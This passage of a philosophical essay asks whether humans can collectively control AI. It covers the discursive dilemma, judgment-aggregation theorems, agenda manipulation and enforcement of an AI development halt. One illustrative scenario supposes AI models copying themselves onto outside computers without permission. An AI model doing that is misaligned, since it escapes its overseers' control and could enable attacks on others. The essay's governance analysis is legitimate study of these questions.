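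Choosing a joint course is harder without a group agent. The votes of 1959 and 1966 counted as decisions because states had already agreed on how the assembly would make them. On this issue, the assembly and the WHO together look much like a group agent, with a goal, reports on the state of the world and a way of acting on those reports. Humanity was not the agent, since most of the people the campaign protected had never heard of the vote. A few parties can choose a joint course without forming an agent, as two companies could by exchanging Goodin's promises, but this gets harder with more parties, because each has to keep track of what all the others will do.

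The case for an agent is strongest when a plan has to change. The campaign first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries. Experience in Nigeria and elsewhere suggested that it was more effective to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it, so the WHO changed its strategy. The assembly could also give up a goal. It launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned worldwide eradication as a near-term aim in 1969, when it was clear that the plan was not working everywhere. The rescuers on Pettit's beach lack this flexibility. Someone had to notice that the old plan was failing, and a new decision had to replace it for everyone involved.

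People can revise shared practices without an agent, as speakers do when a language changes. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, who thought people could live under shared rules without reasoning as a group, would have trusted this kind of adjustment more. But no one can make a language change within a month, and a rule for AI might have to change that fast if, say, a new training method made an old limit on computing power useless.

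Smallpox was also an easier problem because every country gained from being rid of the disease, and a country that kept it got no advantage in trade. Cooperation failed where the virus offered a military advantage. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, described how the Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication, went on to produce smallpox virus by the ton for use in war. The assembly also has limited control over the remaining virus. In 1996 it recommended that the last known stocks be destroyed in 1999, but it then postponed the date, and the United States and Russia still hold them.

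Premise 1 is too strong, because the world deliberately eradicated smallpox without humanity being an agent. A weaker and more plausible version is that humans collectively control AI only if some group is organized well enough to choose a course for AI and revise it. That group could be far smaller than humanity, but its members would then need some further basis for claiming to act for everyone else.

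## The discursive dilemma

A group that will choose and revise a course for AI needs a way to turn its members' views into a view of its own. Majority voting, the obvious way, can give the group contradictory views even when each member's views are consistent. Lawyers noticed this in courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) imagined three judges hearing an appeal against a criminal conviction. The defendant argues that the police coerced his confession and that the court selected the jury improperly. Either complaint, if true, would be enough to overturn the conviction. Judge A thinks the police coerced the confession but finds nothing wrong with the jury. Judge B thinks the reverse. Judge C rejects both complaints. Two of the three judges therefore reject each complaint, but two of the three, A and B, think the conviction should be overturned.

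Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and it has affected real cases. In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the constitutional right to own a handgun binds states and cities as well as the federal government. The lawyers challenging the city argued that it does, under either of two clauses of the Fourteenth Amendment. *The Paradox of McDonald v. City of Chicago* (Cohen, 2011) points out that the justices rejected the argument from the first clause by five votes to four and the argument from the second by eight to one, but still ruled by five to four that the right applies to states and cities. Four justices relied on the first clause and Justice Thomas relied only on the second, which made five votes for the outcome. If the court had counted votes issue by issue, the city would have won.

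### Three blocs vote on a halt

Suppose three blocs of states, with one vote each, must decide whether to halt the development of more capable AI. They all agree that they should halt (r) if and only if the next models are too dangerous to build (p) and they can verify a halt (q).

| | p: the next models are too dangerous to build | q: we can verify a halt | r: we should halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | yes | yes | yes |
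| Bloc B | yes | no | no |
| Bloc C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each bloc's answers are consistent. Bloc B thinks the next models are too dangerous, but that a halt would let cheats pull ahead. Bloc C thinks inspectors could catch the cheats, but sees no danger yet that justifies a halt. Together, however, the blocs have resolved that the models are too dangerous, that they can verify a halt, that they should halt in exactly these circumstances, and that they should not halt.

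The policy therefore depends on which questions go to a vote. If the blocs vote only on r, development continues. If they vote on p and q and then draw the conclusion, they halt, even though two of the three oppose a halt. Nobody's opinion differs between the two procedures, so whoever writes the ballot can choose the policy. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) suggested in *The One and the Many* that judges in this position hold a "metavote" on which method to use. That may work for judges who care more about the law than about who wins. But the blocs could see in advance which method would give them the policy they want, so B and C would outvote A and choose to vote only on r.

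With three premises, a group can unanimously reject a conclusion even when a majority accepts each premise. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition has majority support, but all three workers oppose the purchase. The blocs would likewise all oppose a halt if they added a third condition, that the world can afford the cost, and each bloc rejected a different condition.

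### The List-Pettit theorem

List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise for any group that reasons about connected questions. One might hope to avoid it with a cleverer voting rule, such as requiring a two-thirds majority. But they proved that no rule can meet all of six conditions, which majority voting seems at first to meet. Three of them concern how the rule treats people and propositions:

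- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments. If two people swapped all their answers, the result would be the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept p as accept q, the group accepts both or neither.

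The other three concern the judgments that come out:

- Completeness: for every proposition under consideration, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
- Consistency: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: the group accepts every proposition under consideration that follows logically from the ones it has accepted.

The theorem is that no rule meets all six conditions if two or more people have to judge p, q, "p and q" and their negations.

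The three blocs are enough to prove it for three voters. Since the blocs agree that r holds exactly when p and q do, r can stand for "p and q". Blocs A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and B and C accept not-(p and q). Under systematicity, the rule's verdict on a proposition depends only on which blocs accept it, and adding anonymity means it depends only on how many do. Two blocs accept each of these propositions, so the rule must accept all three or none.

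If the group accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "p and q" as well. But it has also accepted not-(p and q), so its judgments are inconsistent. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of each, namely not-p, not-q, and "p and q". But p follows from "p and q", so the group accepts both p and not-p, which is also inconsistent. Universal domain requires the rule to handle these votes, so no rule meets all the conditions.

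The proof extends to larger groups. Any larger odd-sized group can be formed by adding pairs of voters in which one accepts both p and q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to not-(p and q), so the three propositions still have equal support. If half the voters in an even-sized group accept "p and q" and the other half reject it, the rule must accept both "p and q" and its negation, or neither.

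The proof does not depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule does not help. Requiring unanimity avoids contradictions only by leaving questions unanswered. In the blocs' case, it would leave all three unanswered, and the group could not say whether it should halt.

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit acknowledge that it is demanding. It rules out voting on p and q and then deducing r, which many people would consider sensible. A coherent group has to give up at least one of the six conditions, but it can choose which, and giving one member the power to decide is only one option. So the theorem partly supports premise 2, the claim that a large, divided group is coherent only if it has a central procedure. It shows that equal votes on every question can't guarantee coherence, but not that coherence requires a central authority.

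### How the result differs from Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved a more famous impossibility theorem about voting. List and Pettit (2004) compare the two results in a companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They begin with Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for a single choice between two alternatives, majority voting is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, weighs voters equally, treats the alternatives alike and responds in the right direction when someone changes their vote. Problems can arise when there are more than two alternatives (Arrow's theorem) or several connected questions (the List-Pettit theorem).

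Suppose the blocs must rank three policies: halting AI development, licensing it, and letting it continue freely. Bloc A ranks them in that order. Bloc B ranks licensing first, free development second and a halt third. Bloc C ranks free development first, a halt second and licensing third. Majorities then prefer a halt to licensing, licensing to free development, and free development to a halt, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox.

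Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With at least three alternatives, no rule can produce a consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings while meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the group must prefer one alternative to another if everyone does, that its ranking of two alternatives must depend only on how individuals rank those two, and that no single person's preferences can always prevail.

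Arrow's theorem takes rankings of alternatives as inputs, whereas the List-Pettit theorem takes yes-or-no judgments on propositions. Kornhauser and Sager had already drawn a related distinction between preferences and judgments. Someone who prefers meat does not contradict someone who prefers fish, but if they disagree about which is healthier, they can't both be right. Whether inspectors can verify a halt is a matter of judgment, while whether a state would rather risk a catastrophe or fall behind its rivals is partly a matter of preference.

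List and Pettit's conditions also differ from Arrow's. Anonymity is stricter than Arrow's ban on dictators, since a rule that gave one bloc two votes would violate anonymity without making anyone a dictator. Systematicity is stricter than Arrow's condition on pairs of alternatives, because it requires the same treatment for every proposition. But List and Pettit do not need to assume, as Arrow does, that the group follows unanimous opinion.

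Neither paradox implies the other. In an example from List and Pettit, adapted here to the three blocs, each bloc ranks packages of answers to p and q. Each bloc ranks its own package first, and A and B both rank C's package second. C's package, "not too dangerous, but verifiable", therefore beats every other package in a head-to-head vote, so there is no circle. Separate votes on p, q and r still contradict each other.

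Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, treat "x is better than y" as a judgment and derive Arrow's theorem, for the case where nobody is indifferent between alternatives, from a theorem about judgments. On this view, Arrow's problem with rankings is one instance of a wider problem with logically connected judgments.

### How far the problem reaches

The theorem shows only that contradictions are possible. Cohen reports at least two dozen voting paradoxes in the history of the US Supreme Court, which has decided many thousands of cases. If three voters each tossed one coin to answer p and another to answer q, the pattern in the table would come up in 6 of the 64 possible results, or about 9% of the time. With a very large number of coin-tossers, the chance of a contradiction approaches 25%, because there is about a one in four chance that p and q each win a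 majority, while only about a quarter of the voters accept both. But people don't form opinions at random, and governments that fear AI may also be more willing to believe that inspections would work. If the same governments accept both premises, the contradiction disappears.

Governments also seldom vote on shared premises. They usually bargain over the text of an agreement, which each can sign for its own reasons. One might want a halt to protect jobs, and another to stop a rival from taking the lead. Neither would then accept that they should halt exactly when p and q are true. Without an agreed link between the questions, the same three majorities would not contradict each other.

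A group that faces only one yes-or-no question escapes the dilemma. If humanity could vote once on whether to halt AI development, and never on anything connected with it, a majority vote would be coherent. This would be hard to arrange, because a halt raises further questions about which models it covers, who inspects them and what happens to a state that cheats. Connected questions can also come up months apart. List and Pettit give the example of a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. An AI authority might vote to inspect every large training run and later to freeze its own budget. It would then have to cut something else, and there might be no majority for any particular cut.

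Rich and Knowlton (2025) argue in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* that even courts do not face the dilemma in its usual form. Many courts publish the judges' separate reasons along with the outcome, and both can influence later law, so the court need not discard either set of votes. An international assembly could similarly vote on whether to halt and let each state publish its reasons. This would make the disagreement easier to understand, but the assembly's staff would still need to know whether to prepare for a halt, and the published reasons would support a different answer from the vote.

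The dilemma may be more serious for expert panels than for assemblies of states. *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law* (Chilton and Tingley, 2012) argues that international bodies are especially prone to it when they judge scientific questions, because a scientific conclusion often depends on a chain of other claims. Its example is the use of antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster. Whether this endangers people depends on how much resistance it creates in bacteria, whether the resistance passes to bacteria in humans, and whether it then makes medical treatment fail. Two scientific committees of the European Union disagreed about the second step, and the manufacturer of one banned antibiotic used the more skeptical committee's work to challenge the ban in court.

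Judging whether an AI model is too dangerous is similar. A panel might have to decide whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether its safeguards would hold, and whether a thief could copy it. So p, a premise for the three blocs, would be a conclusion for the panel, and the panel could contradict itself before the blocs voted. Chilton and Tingley add that incoherent rulings do more damage internationally, because states can refuse to comply with them.

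Their main real example is less clear than *McDonald*. In *Fretté v. France* (2002), seven judges at the European Court of Human Rights considered whether France had discriminated against a gay man by refusing to let him adopt. They decided by four to three that the relevant article applied. Of those four, three found discrimination and one did not. The other three judges rejected the claim because they thought the article did not apply, so France won by four to three. But as Chilton and Tingley acknowledge, those three never voted on whether there was discrimination. If all three had found none, the majorities would have been consistent.

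### Changing course when the evidence changes

A group whose judgments are consistent can still have trouble responding to new information. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, compare two ways to respond. The members can revise their own judgments and vote again, or the group can revise the judgments it reached in its last vote. Ideally, both would give the same result.

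Their example of how this can fail is about the climate, but it works equally well for AI. Suppose three blocs consider whether the newest models can copy themselves onto outside computers without permission, whether this ability would lead to a major cyberattack within a year, and whether there will be such an attack. At first, all three deny that the models can copy themselves. Bloc A expects an attack anyway, from human hackers. Bloc B thinks self-copying would lead to an attack but does not expect one. Bloc C answers no to all three questions. Then a laboratory proves that the models can copy themselves.

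| | Models can copy themselves | Self-copying would lead to an attack | There will be an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority before the news | no | no | no |
| Bloc A after the news | yes | no | yes |
| Bloc B after the news | yes | yes | yes |
| Bloc C after the news | yes | no | no |
| New majority | yes | no | yes |
| Old majority view, revised | yes | no | no |

Bloc B now expects an attack, because it still believes self-copying would lead to one. A new vote therefore produces a majority that expects an attack. But if the group instead revises its old collective view, it accepts the news about self-copying and still expects no attack, because it never accepted that self-copying would lead to one. Both sets of answers are consistent, but they call for different policies. The new vote also makes the group look irrational, since it changed its mind about the attack because of a discovery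 that, by its own account, would not lead to one.

Dietrich and List prove that this problem is general too. It arises whenever the questions include three or more propositions that can't all be true together, though any smaller selection of them can. An earlier version of the paper, *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2021), sets out five conditions on the voting rule, all of which majority voting meets. The rule must satisfy universal domain and systematicity. It must not give the same result whatever people think, and it must not drop a proposition because one more person supports it. Nor may the group accept exactly those propositions that every member of some fixed subgroup accepts.

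They also assume that anyone who revises their judgments accepts what they learn, changes nothing if they already accepted it, and keeps their judgments complete and consistent. Under these assumptions, no rule that meets the five conditions can guarantee that voting again will give the same result as revising the old one. A group can restore the agreement by voting on premises and deducing conclusions from them, but it must then revise its judgments from the premises too. If such a group treated "there will be an attack" as a conclusion, it could receive proof that an attack was coming and still not accept it, because its votes on the premises had not changed.

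This makes it harder to delegate AI policy. An assembly of nearly two hundred states can't meet after every discovery about a new model, so it would probably want its staff to update the last resolution. The staff could reason perfectly from the assembly's resolutions and still reach a policy that the assembly would reject if it voted that day.

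## Whether a coherent group needs a central authority

The List-Pettit theorem assumes that every member of a group counts equally. Suppose that assumption is dropped, but a group voting on p, q and "p and q" must still always reach complete and consistent answers and treat every question in the same way. List (2009) reports in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that only dictatorships meet these conditions, meaning that the group's answers are always those of one fixed member, whatever the others think.

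This does not prove premise 2, that a large, divided group is coherent only if it has a central procedure, though it appears to on the most alarming reading of "central". The group could instead give up a different condition by giving some questions priority over others, leaving some unanswered, or relying on its members having similar opinions. Each option gives power to somebody, though not always to a central authority.

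The vote by three blocs of states on halting AI development is a useful test of whether a coherent group needs a central authority. Blocs A and B think the next models are too dangerous to build, and Blocs A and C think they can verify a halt. Only Bloc A believes both and therefore favours a halt.

### Voting on the premises

The blocs could vote on p and q and deduce r. That rules out contradictions, because p and q are logically independent and together settle r. But it leads to the halt that two of the three blocs oppose.

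This procedure gives power to whoever chooses the premises. Suppose instead that only Bloc A thought a halt was verifiable, because Bloc B expected inspectors to miss secret data centres and Bloc C expected states to keep the inspectors out. A vote on q would fail by two to one. But an official who wanted q to pass could split it into two questions, whether states would admit inspectors and whether the inspectors would find everything. Each would pass by two to one, and the group would conclude that it could verify a halt.

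Members can also gain by lying. List describes a judge who pretends to reject a premise to block a verdict. Bloc C could do the same by voting that a halt is unverifiable, and Bloc B by voting that the models are safe enough. Either lie would defeat the halt, so it goes ahead only if both opponents answer honestly. A rule is immune to such lies only if it decides each question independently of the answers to the others, and if extra support never counts against a proposition. Voting on premises is not immune because it derives r from the votes on p and q.

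### Dividing the questions between bodies

List and Pettit also describe a distributed version of the procedure, in which different parts of a group specialize in settling different premises. A panel of scientists could decide whether the models are too dangerous, and an inspectorate could decide whether a halt is verifiable. A treaty would require a halt if both said yes. In a jury trial, the judge similarly settles questions of law and the jury settles the facts.

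This would produce a coherent policy with no single body in charge of it. The scientists would not need to consult the inspectors, because every combination of their answers is consistent with some answer about a halt. Any government that had read the treaty and the two findings could draw the conclusion without special authority.

Each body could prevent a halt by answering no, but neither could impose one alone. Whoever drafted the treaty would have more power than either body, since they could instead have required a halt when just one said yes. Anyone who appointed both bodies would also have more power than either. If one state chose all the scientists and all the inspectors, dividing the work between them would put no real limit on that state's power.

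The arrangement also works only while the questions are logically independent. If one body decided how many training runs to inspect and another set the inspection budget, each could decide sensibly and the budget could still be too small to pay for the inspections. The group would need a rule about which decision takes priority.

### Deciding in sequence

One such rule is that earlier decisions bind later ones. The group votes on a question only if its earlier answers don't settle it, and otherwise deduces the answer from them. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, note that many real institutions work like this, because their earlier decisions create legal commitments or are too hard to reverse. The answers are always consistent, but they can depend on the order of the questions. For the three blocs, the result depends on which question comes last.

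| Last question | p: too dangerous | q: verifiable | r: halt | Same answers as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | yes | yes | yes | Bloc A |
| q | yes | no | no | Bloc B |
| p | no | yes | no | Bloc C |

The group overrules its own majority on the last question, and each possible result matches one bloc's views in full. A chair who set the order of the questions could therefore make any bloc's views the group's, using only majority votes and logic.

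Some voting orders are also bad ways to reason. If the blocs vote on the danger and then on the halt, they have to conclude that a halt is unverifiable, although most of them think it is verifiable and nobody has produced any evidence. Dietrich and List give a similar example, in which a three-member government votes to take action against a country and then votes that action is right if and only if the country has weapons of mass destruction. The government deduces that the country has them, although two of the three members think it does not.

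A treaty could prevent this by requiring votes on facts before votes on policy. List points out that dependence on order can be a virtue when some propositions deserve priority, as constitutional principles do over ordinary laws. Fixing the order would shift power from the chair to the treaty's drafters, but the order could still affect the result. Dietrich and List prove that, for questions connected like these, a rule with the same threshold for every vote gives the same answers in every order only if the threshold is unanimity.

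A group can avoid relying on either premises or sequences by adopting whichever consistent set of answers disagrees least with its members' answers in total. This favours no member and no question, and anyone can do the arithmetic. For the three blocs, however, it happens to produce a three-way tie, because adopting any one bloc's view leaves four disagreements and rejecting all three propositions leaves five. The group would need another rule to break the tie, and members could still gain by lying about their views.

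### Requiring more than a majority

Another option is to accept a proposition only if it has very wide support, with the threshold depending on how the propositions are connected. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if they cannot all be true together, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. Let *k* be the number of propositions in the largest such set. A group never contradicts itself if it accepts only propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept.

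For the blocs, the largest set consists of "the models are too dangerous", "we can verify a halt" and "we should not halt", so *k* is 3 and any threshold above two thirds is enough. If more than two thirds of the members accepted each proposition, fewer than one third would reject each, and the members who reject at least one would add up to less than the whole group. Somebody would then have to accept all three, which is impossible if every member is consistent. The same reasoning works for any *k*, with fewer than 1/*k* of the members rejecting each proposition.

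A threshold of exactly two thirds is too low, because each of the three conflicting propositions has the support of two blocs out of three. "More than two thirds" means unanimity when there are three votes, and at least 129 votes in an assembly of 193 states. The number rises as a policy depends on more conditions. If a halt also had to be affordable, *k* would be 4 and the assembly would need 145 votes. With ten conditions, it would need 176.

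A supermajority threshold leaves many questions unanswered. Suppose 70 out of 100 states think the models are too dangerous and 70 think a halt is verifiable, but only 40 think both. The group declares that the models are too dangerous and that it can verify a halt, but takes no position on whether to halt, because neither the 40 in favour nor the 60 against reach the threshold. It avoids contradicting itself by not drawing the obvious conclusion. Dietrich and List prove that, when questions are connected like these and share the same threshold, only unanimity guarantees that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. Requiring unanimity leaves even more questions unanswered.

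If a group needs more than two-thirds of its members to agree before it acts, any third can block a decision, and the outcome then depends on the default. If companies may build new models until the group forbids it, that third can keep development going. If a treaty bans the largest training runs until the group allows them, the same third can keep the ban in place. A supermajority rule therefore gives power to blocking minorities and to whoever chose the default.

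### Vetoes and oligarchies

A group might want to leave some questions open but still accept what follows from its decisions. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, show that this is hard to do without vetoes. They consider rules for combining members' judgments that treat every proposition in the same way, commit the group to whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted, and adopt any complete set of answers that all the members share. For questions like the blocs', the only such rules are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup does.

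Each of these oligarchs can stop the group from taking a view on any given question. If Blocs A and B were the oligarchs, the group would say that the models are too dangerous and leave the other two questions open. If all members must count equally, everyone is an oligarch and every decision has to be unanimous. If the group must answer every question, there can be only one oligarch, a dictator.

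A group can answer every question without a dictator if it may use different rules for different questions. But Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, find that it must still be an oligarchy if it decides each question separately and follows its members when they agree on everything. When the oligarchs disagree, the group gives a default answer. For the blocs' three questions, the default has to be no if there is more than one oligarch. If all 193 states in an assembly were oligarchs, one state could turn all three answers into no even if the other 192 answered yes to everything.

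These vetoes favour AI development only because of how the blocs framed the policy. Suppose a treaty allowed companies to build a model only if it was safe and they could contain it in an emergency. This rule has the same logical structure, so the default would again be no, but now any oligarch could block the model. A group might try to avoid defaults by treating yes and no alike on every question. Dietrich and List (2005) prove in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* that, for questions like these, if a group does this and always reaches complete and consistent answers, the result depends on only one member.

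These theorems are the best evidence for a demanding version of premise 2. However, they all apply only to rules that settle each proposition without regard to what members think about the others. Voting on premises, voting in sequence and minimizing disagreement don't work this way, so they can be coherent without giving anyone a permanent veto. Even an oligarchy may not be very centralized, because if every state has a veto, no state can impose a decision on the others.

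### When opinions line up

Ordinary majority voting is sometimes enough to make a group coherent. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) covers groups whose members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. If such a group has an odd number of members, no proposition can win without the middle member's support. The majority therefore agrees with that member about everything, and the group is consistent if that member is.

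The three blocs do not fit on such a line because each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. Each needs an end since Bloc A alone wants a halt, Bloc B alone thinks a halt is unverifiable, and Bloc C alone denies the danger. If Bloc C came to agree with Bloc B about verification, the blocs could stand in the order A, B, C. The majority would then adopt Bloc B's view that the models are too dangerous but a halt is unverifiable. Bloc B would get its way on everything, but it would not be a dictator, because A and C could outvote it whenever they agreed.

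Governments' opinions may not fall along a single line, because they depend both on how much each government fears AI and on how far it trusts its rivals. A government can be terrified of AI and still expect others to cheat on a halt, as Bloc B does. Discussion might bring opinions closer to a single line, though no treaty can guarantee it.

Majority votes on p, q and r can be consistent even if the group's members don't fit perfectly on a line. It is enough that no member holds one particular combination of views. For example, suppose no government both thought the models too dangerous and opposed a halt. There could not be a majority for each of these views, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would hold both views.

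### Whether groups have to be rational

Premise 2 may require too much of groups. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that group agency is not wholly rational. People can report their own intentions, but a group has no such first-person access. Others can identify its intentions only by applying a rule, such as majority, to its members' attitudes. The rules people actually use sometimes give inconsistent results, so real groups sometimes have inconsistent intentions.

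List and Pettit suggest a straw-vote procedure, in which members who find a contradiction vote on which answer to revise. Flanagan points out that this procedure is itself a rule and that courts do not take such a vote when their majorities conflict. Flanagan also notes that majorities can form a cycle when there are three or more options. The blocs would have three options, changing the group's answer to p, q or r, and each would presumably want the change that made the group's answers match its own.

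Flanagan may be right about what counts as a group's intention, but inspectors still need instructions they can follow. They cannot obey one order to stop a training run and another to let it continue. So a group mainly needs to be coherent in the decisions that people have to act on, which makes coherence easier to achieve.

Other critics also do not resolve this practical problem. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, deny that the theorem's conditions describe or bind the judgments of real groups. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, an empirical test of the discursive dilemma, concludes that theories of judgment aggregation are relevant to how institutions are designed, not to whether groups have minds. The relevant question for controlling AI is how to design institutions.

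### Manipulating the agenda

A defender of central authority could argue that shared procedures are too easy to rig. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, shows that changing the wording of a ballot can reverse its result. Suppose the blocs vote only on whether the models are too dangerous and whether to halt, and the results are yes to the first and no to the second. An official then replaces the second question with "Should we halt if and only if the models are too dangerous?" Bloc A says yes, and so does Bloc C, which thinks inspections would work and that danger is the only missing condition for a halt. Both results are now yes, which together require a halt. The two ballots collect the same information, because each bloc's answers to one determine its answers to the other.

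Dietrich proves that if a group's decision rule always gives complete and consistent answers, and rewording the ballot can never change them, the rule must either be a dictatorship or give the same answers whatever the members think. This holds for any agenda with at least two questions that are not trivially related. A dictatorship is protected because the dictator's opinions do not depend on how an official words the ballot.

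The risk of a rigged vote is a poor reason to want a dictator, who would prevent rigging only by making everyone else's vote worthless. Rigging a ballot requires some control over it, and states can divide that control. They could agree on the wording in a treaty, let any member add a question, or draw the order of the votes by lot. Dietrich recommends voting on agreed premises, which protects the group's answers to those premises from rigging. States would still argue about which premises to use, but they could do so before they knew which choice would favour them.

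### Procedure, operator and power holder

Premise 2 is persuasive partly because it treats three kinds of centralization as one. A group has a common procedure if its members accept the same rule for turning their views into decisions. It has a single operator if one body runs the procedure. It has a single power holder if someone can get their way whatever the others think.

A national election can follow a common procedure with or without a single operator. One Election Commission runs India's parliamentary elections, while thousands of state and local offices run presidential elections in the United States. The Election Commission does a great deal of work and has some discretion in doing it, but it does not choose the government. An operator becomes more like a power holder when it can also pick the premises, set the order of the votes or break ties as it likes.

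Having a single ruler does not guarantee coherence either. The theorems treat a dictatorship as coherent because they assume that the dictator is coherent, but a real ruler might ban a training method in March and subsidize it in April.

Coherence requires some centralization. The members have to work from the same rule, list of questions and record of past decisions. Otherwise one government might think a halt was in force while another thought the vote had failed. They also need a way to break ties and settle conflicts between specialized bodies. A secretariat would make this easier, especially if the evidence about AI changed every month, but several bodies could share the work and governments could check the results themselves.

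So premise 2 is true if a central procedure means a common procedure, and false if it means a single operator or power holder. Premise 3 then needs more support, because a common procedure is not in itself a singleton. However, a common procedure only settles what the group has decided, so a state that voted against a halt would know the decision and could still go on building.

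## Whether binding everyone requires a global enforcer

A state that opposes a halt and keeps building AI puts everyone who stopped at a disadvantage. According to premise 3, only a world government or other singleton could prevent this. Putting numbers on this prisoner's dilemma between AI developers helps clarify what an enforcer would have to do. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to slow down or race, and each scores the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The American score comes first in each pair.

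| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side gains a point by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down. A world government could make slowing down the better choice for each side, whatever the other did, by penalizing whoever raced by more than one point. If it caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than two points. But the penalty need not come from a government. Losing access to foreign chips or markets would have the same effect if the loss were large and likely enough.

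The two states can also penalize each other. Suppose they choose again every year, and each slows down until it catches the other racing. A state that cheats gains one point in the first year and then loses one point in every later year, because both are then racing. This reciprocity works only if the later years matter. If a year's lead gave the cheat a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, the other side could not retaliate.

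The scores assume that winning the race is good for the winner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the incentive to defect "illusory", because a superintelligence that nobody could control would be a disaster for its builders too. A government that believed this would have no reason to race and would need no enforcer to stop it. But governments disagree about the danger, and those that doubt it are the most likely to refuse to join an agreement.

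### How much one holdout matters

Suppose each actor able to build dangerous AI complies with a halt with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* comply is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.90 for two actors, 0.86 for three and 0.60 for ten. If 0.95 is the probability for a single year, even two actors have only about a 36% chance of both complying for ten years. According to the draft treaty, a halt might have to last for decades.

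Actors' decisions are not really independent. If all ten would either comply together or break the agreement together, the chance of full compliance would return to 0.95. The calculation also treats every violation as a success. If the other actors detected and stopped nine out of ten violations, each actor's chance of getting away with one would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the chance that none of the ten succeeded would rise from 0.60 to 0.95. An enforcer could do this, but so could anyone else who could find and stop violators in time.

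Economists call a problem a weakest-link problem when one holdout is enough to ruin the result. Eradicating smallpox was an example, because any country that still had the virus could reinfect the rest. Climate change is different. The damage depends on total emissions, so a treaty that covered 95% of them would provide most of the benefit.

An uncontrollable superintelligence is a weakest-link danger, as is a freely downloadable model that could help people make a pandemic virus, because one would be enough to cause the harm. Mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence depend more on how widely economies adopt AI, so a few holdouts would do less harm, although their cheaper goods would put pressure on everyone else. Cyberattacks fall in between, since more attackers generally do more damage, but one very capable attacker might be able to shut down a power grid.

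Even a weakest-link danger takes time to arrive if the holdout is far behind. The proposed treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. Catching up with today's best systems would also fall short of building a superintelligence. A deal between the two countries could therefore delay the danger, but a long halt would eventually have to cover everyone.

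### The case for central enforcement

Bostrom lists several problems that may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers at the top. These include a dangerous arms race and a race to colonize space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. Evolution might also favour beings whose lives are not worth living, and no single state could change the conditions that favoured them. One state or small group might get far ahead in technology and use its lead to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom points out that this state or group might itself become a singleton, but that a singleton people had set up in advance could have shared the benefits more fairly.

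Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes a more general argument for enforcement. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Suppose, for example, that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The United States might have banned nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed, even if governments had confiscated glass and batteries and raided private homes.

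The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

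- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

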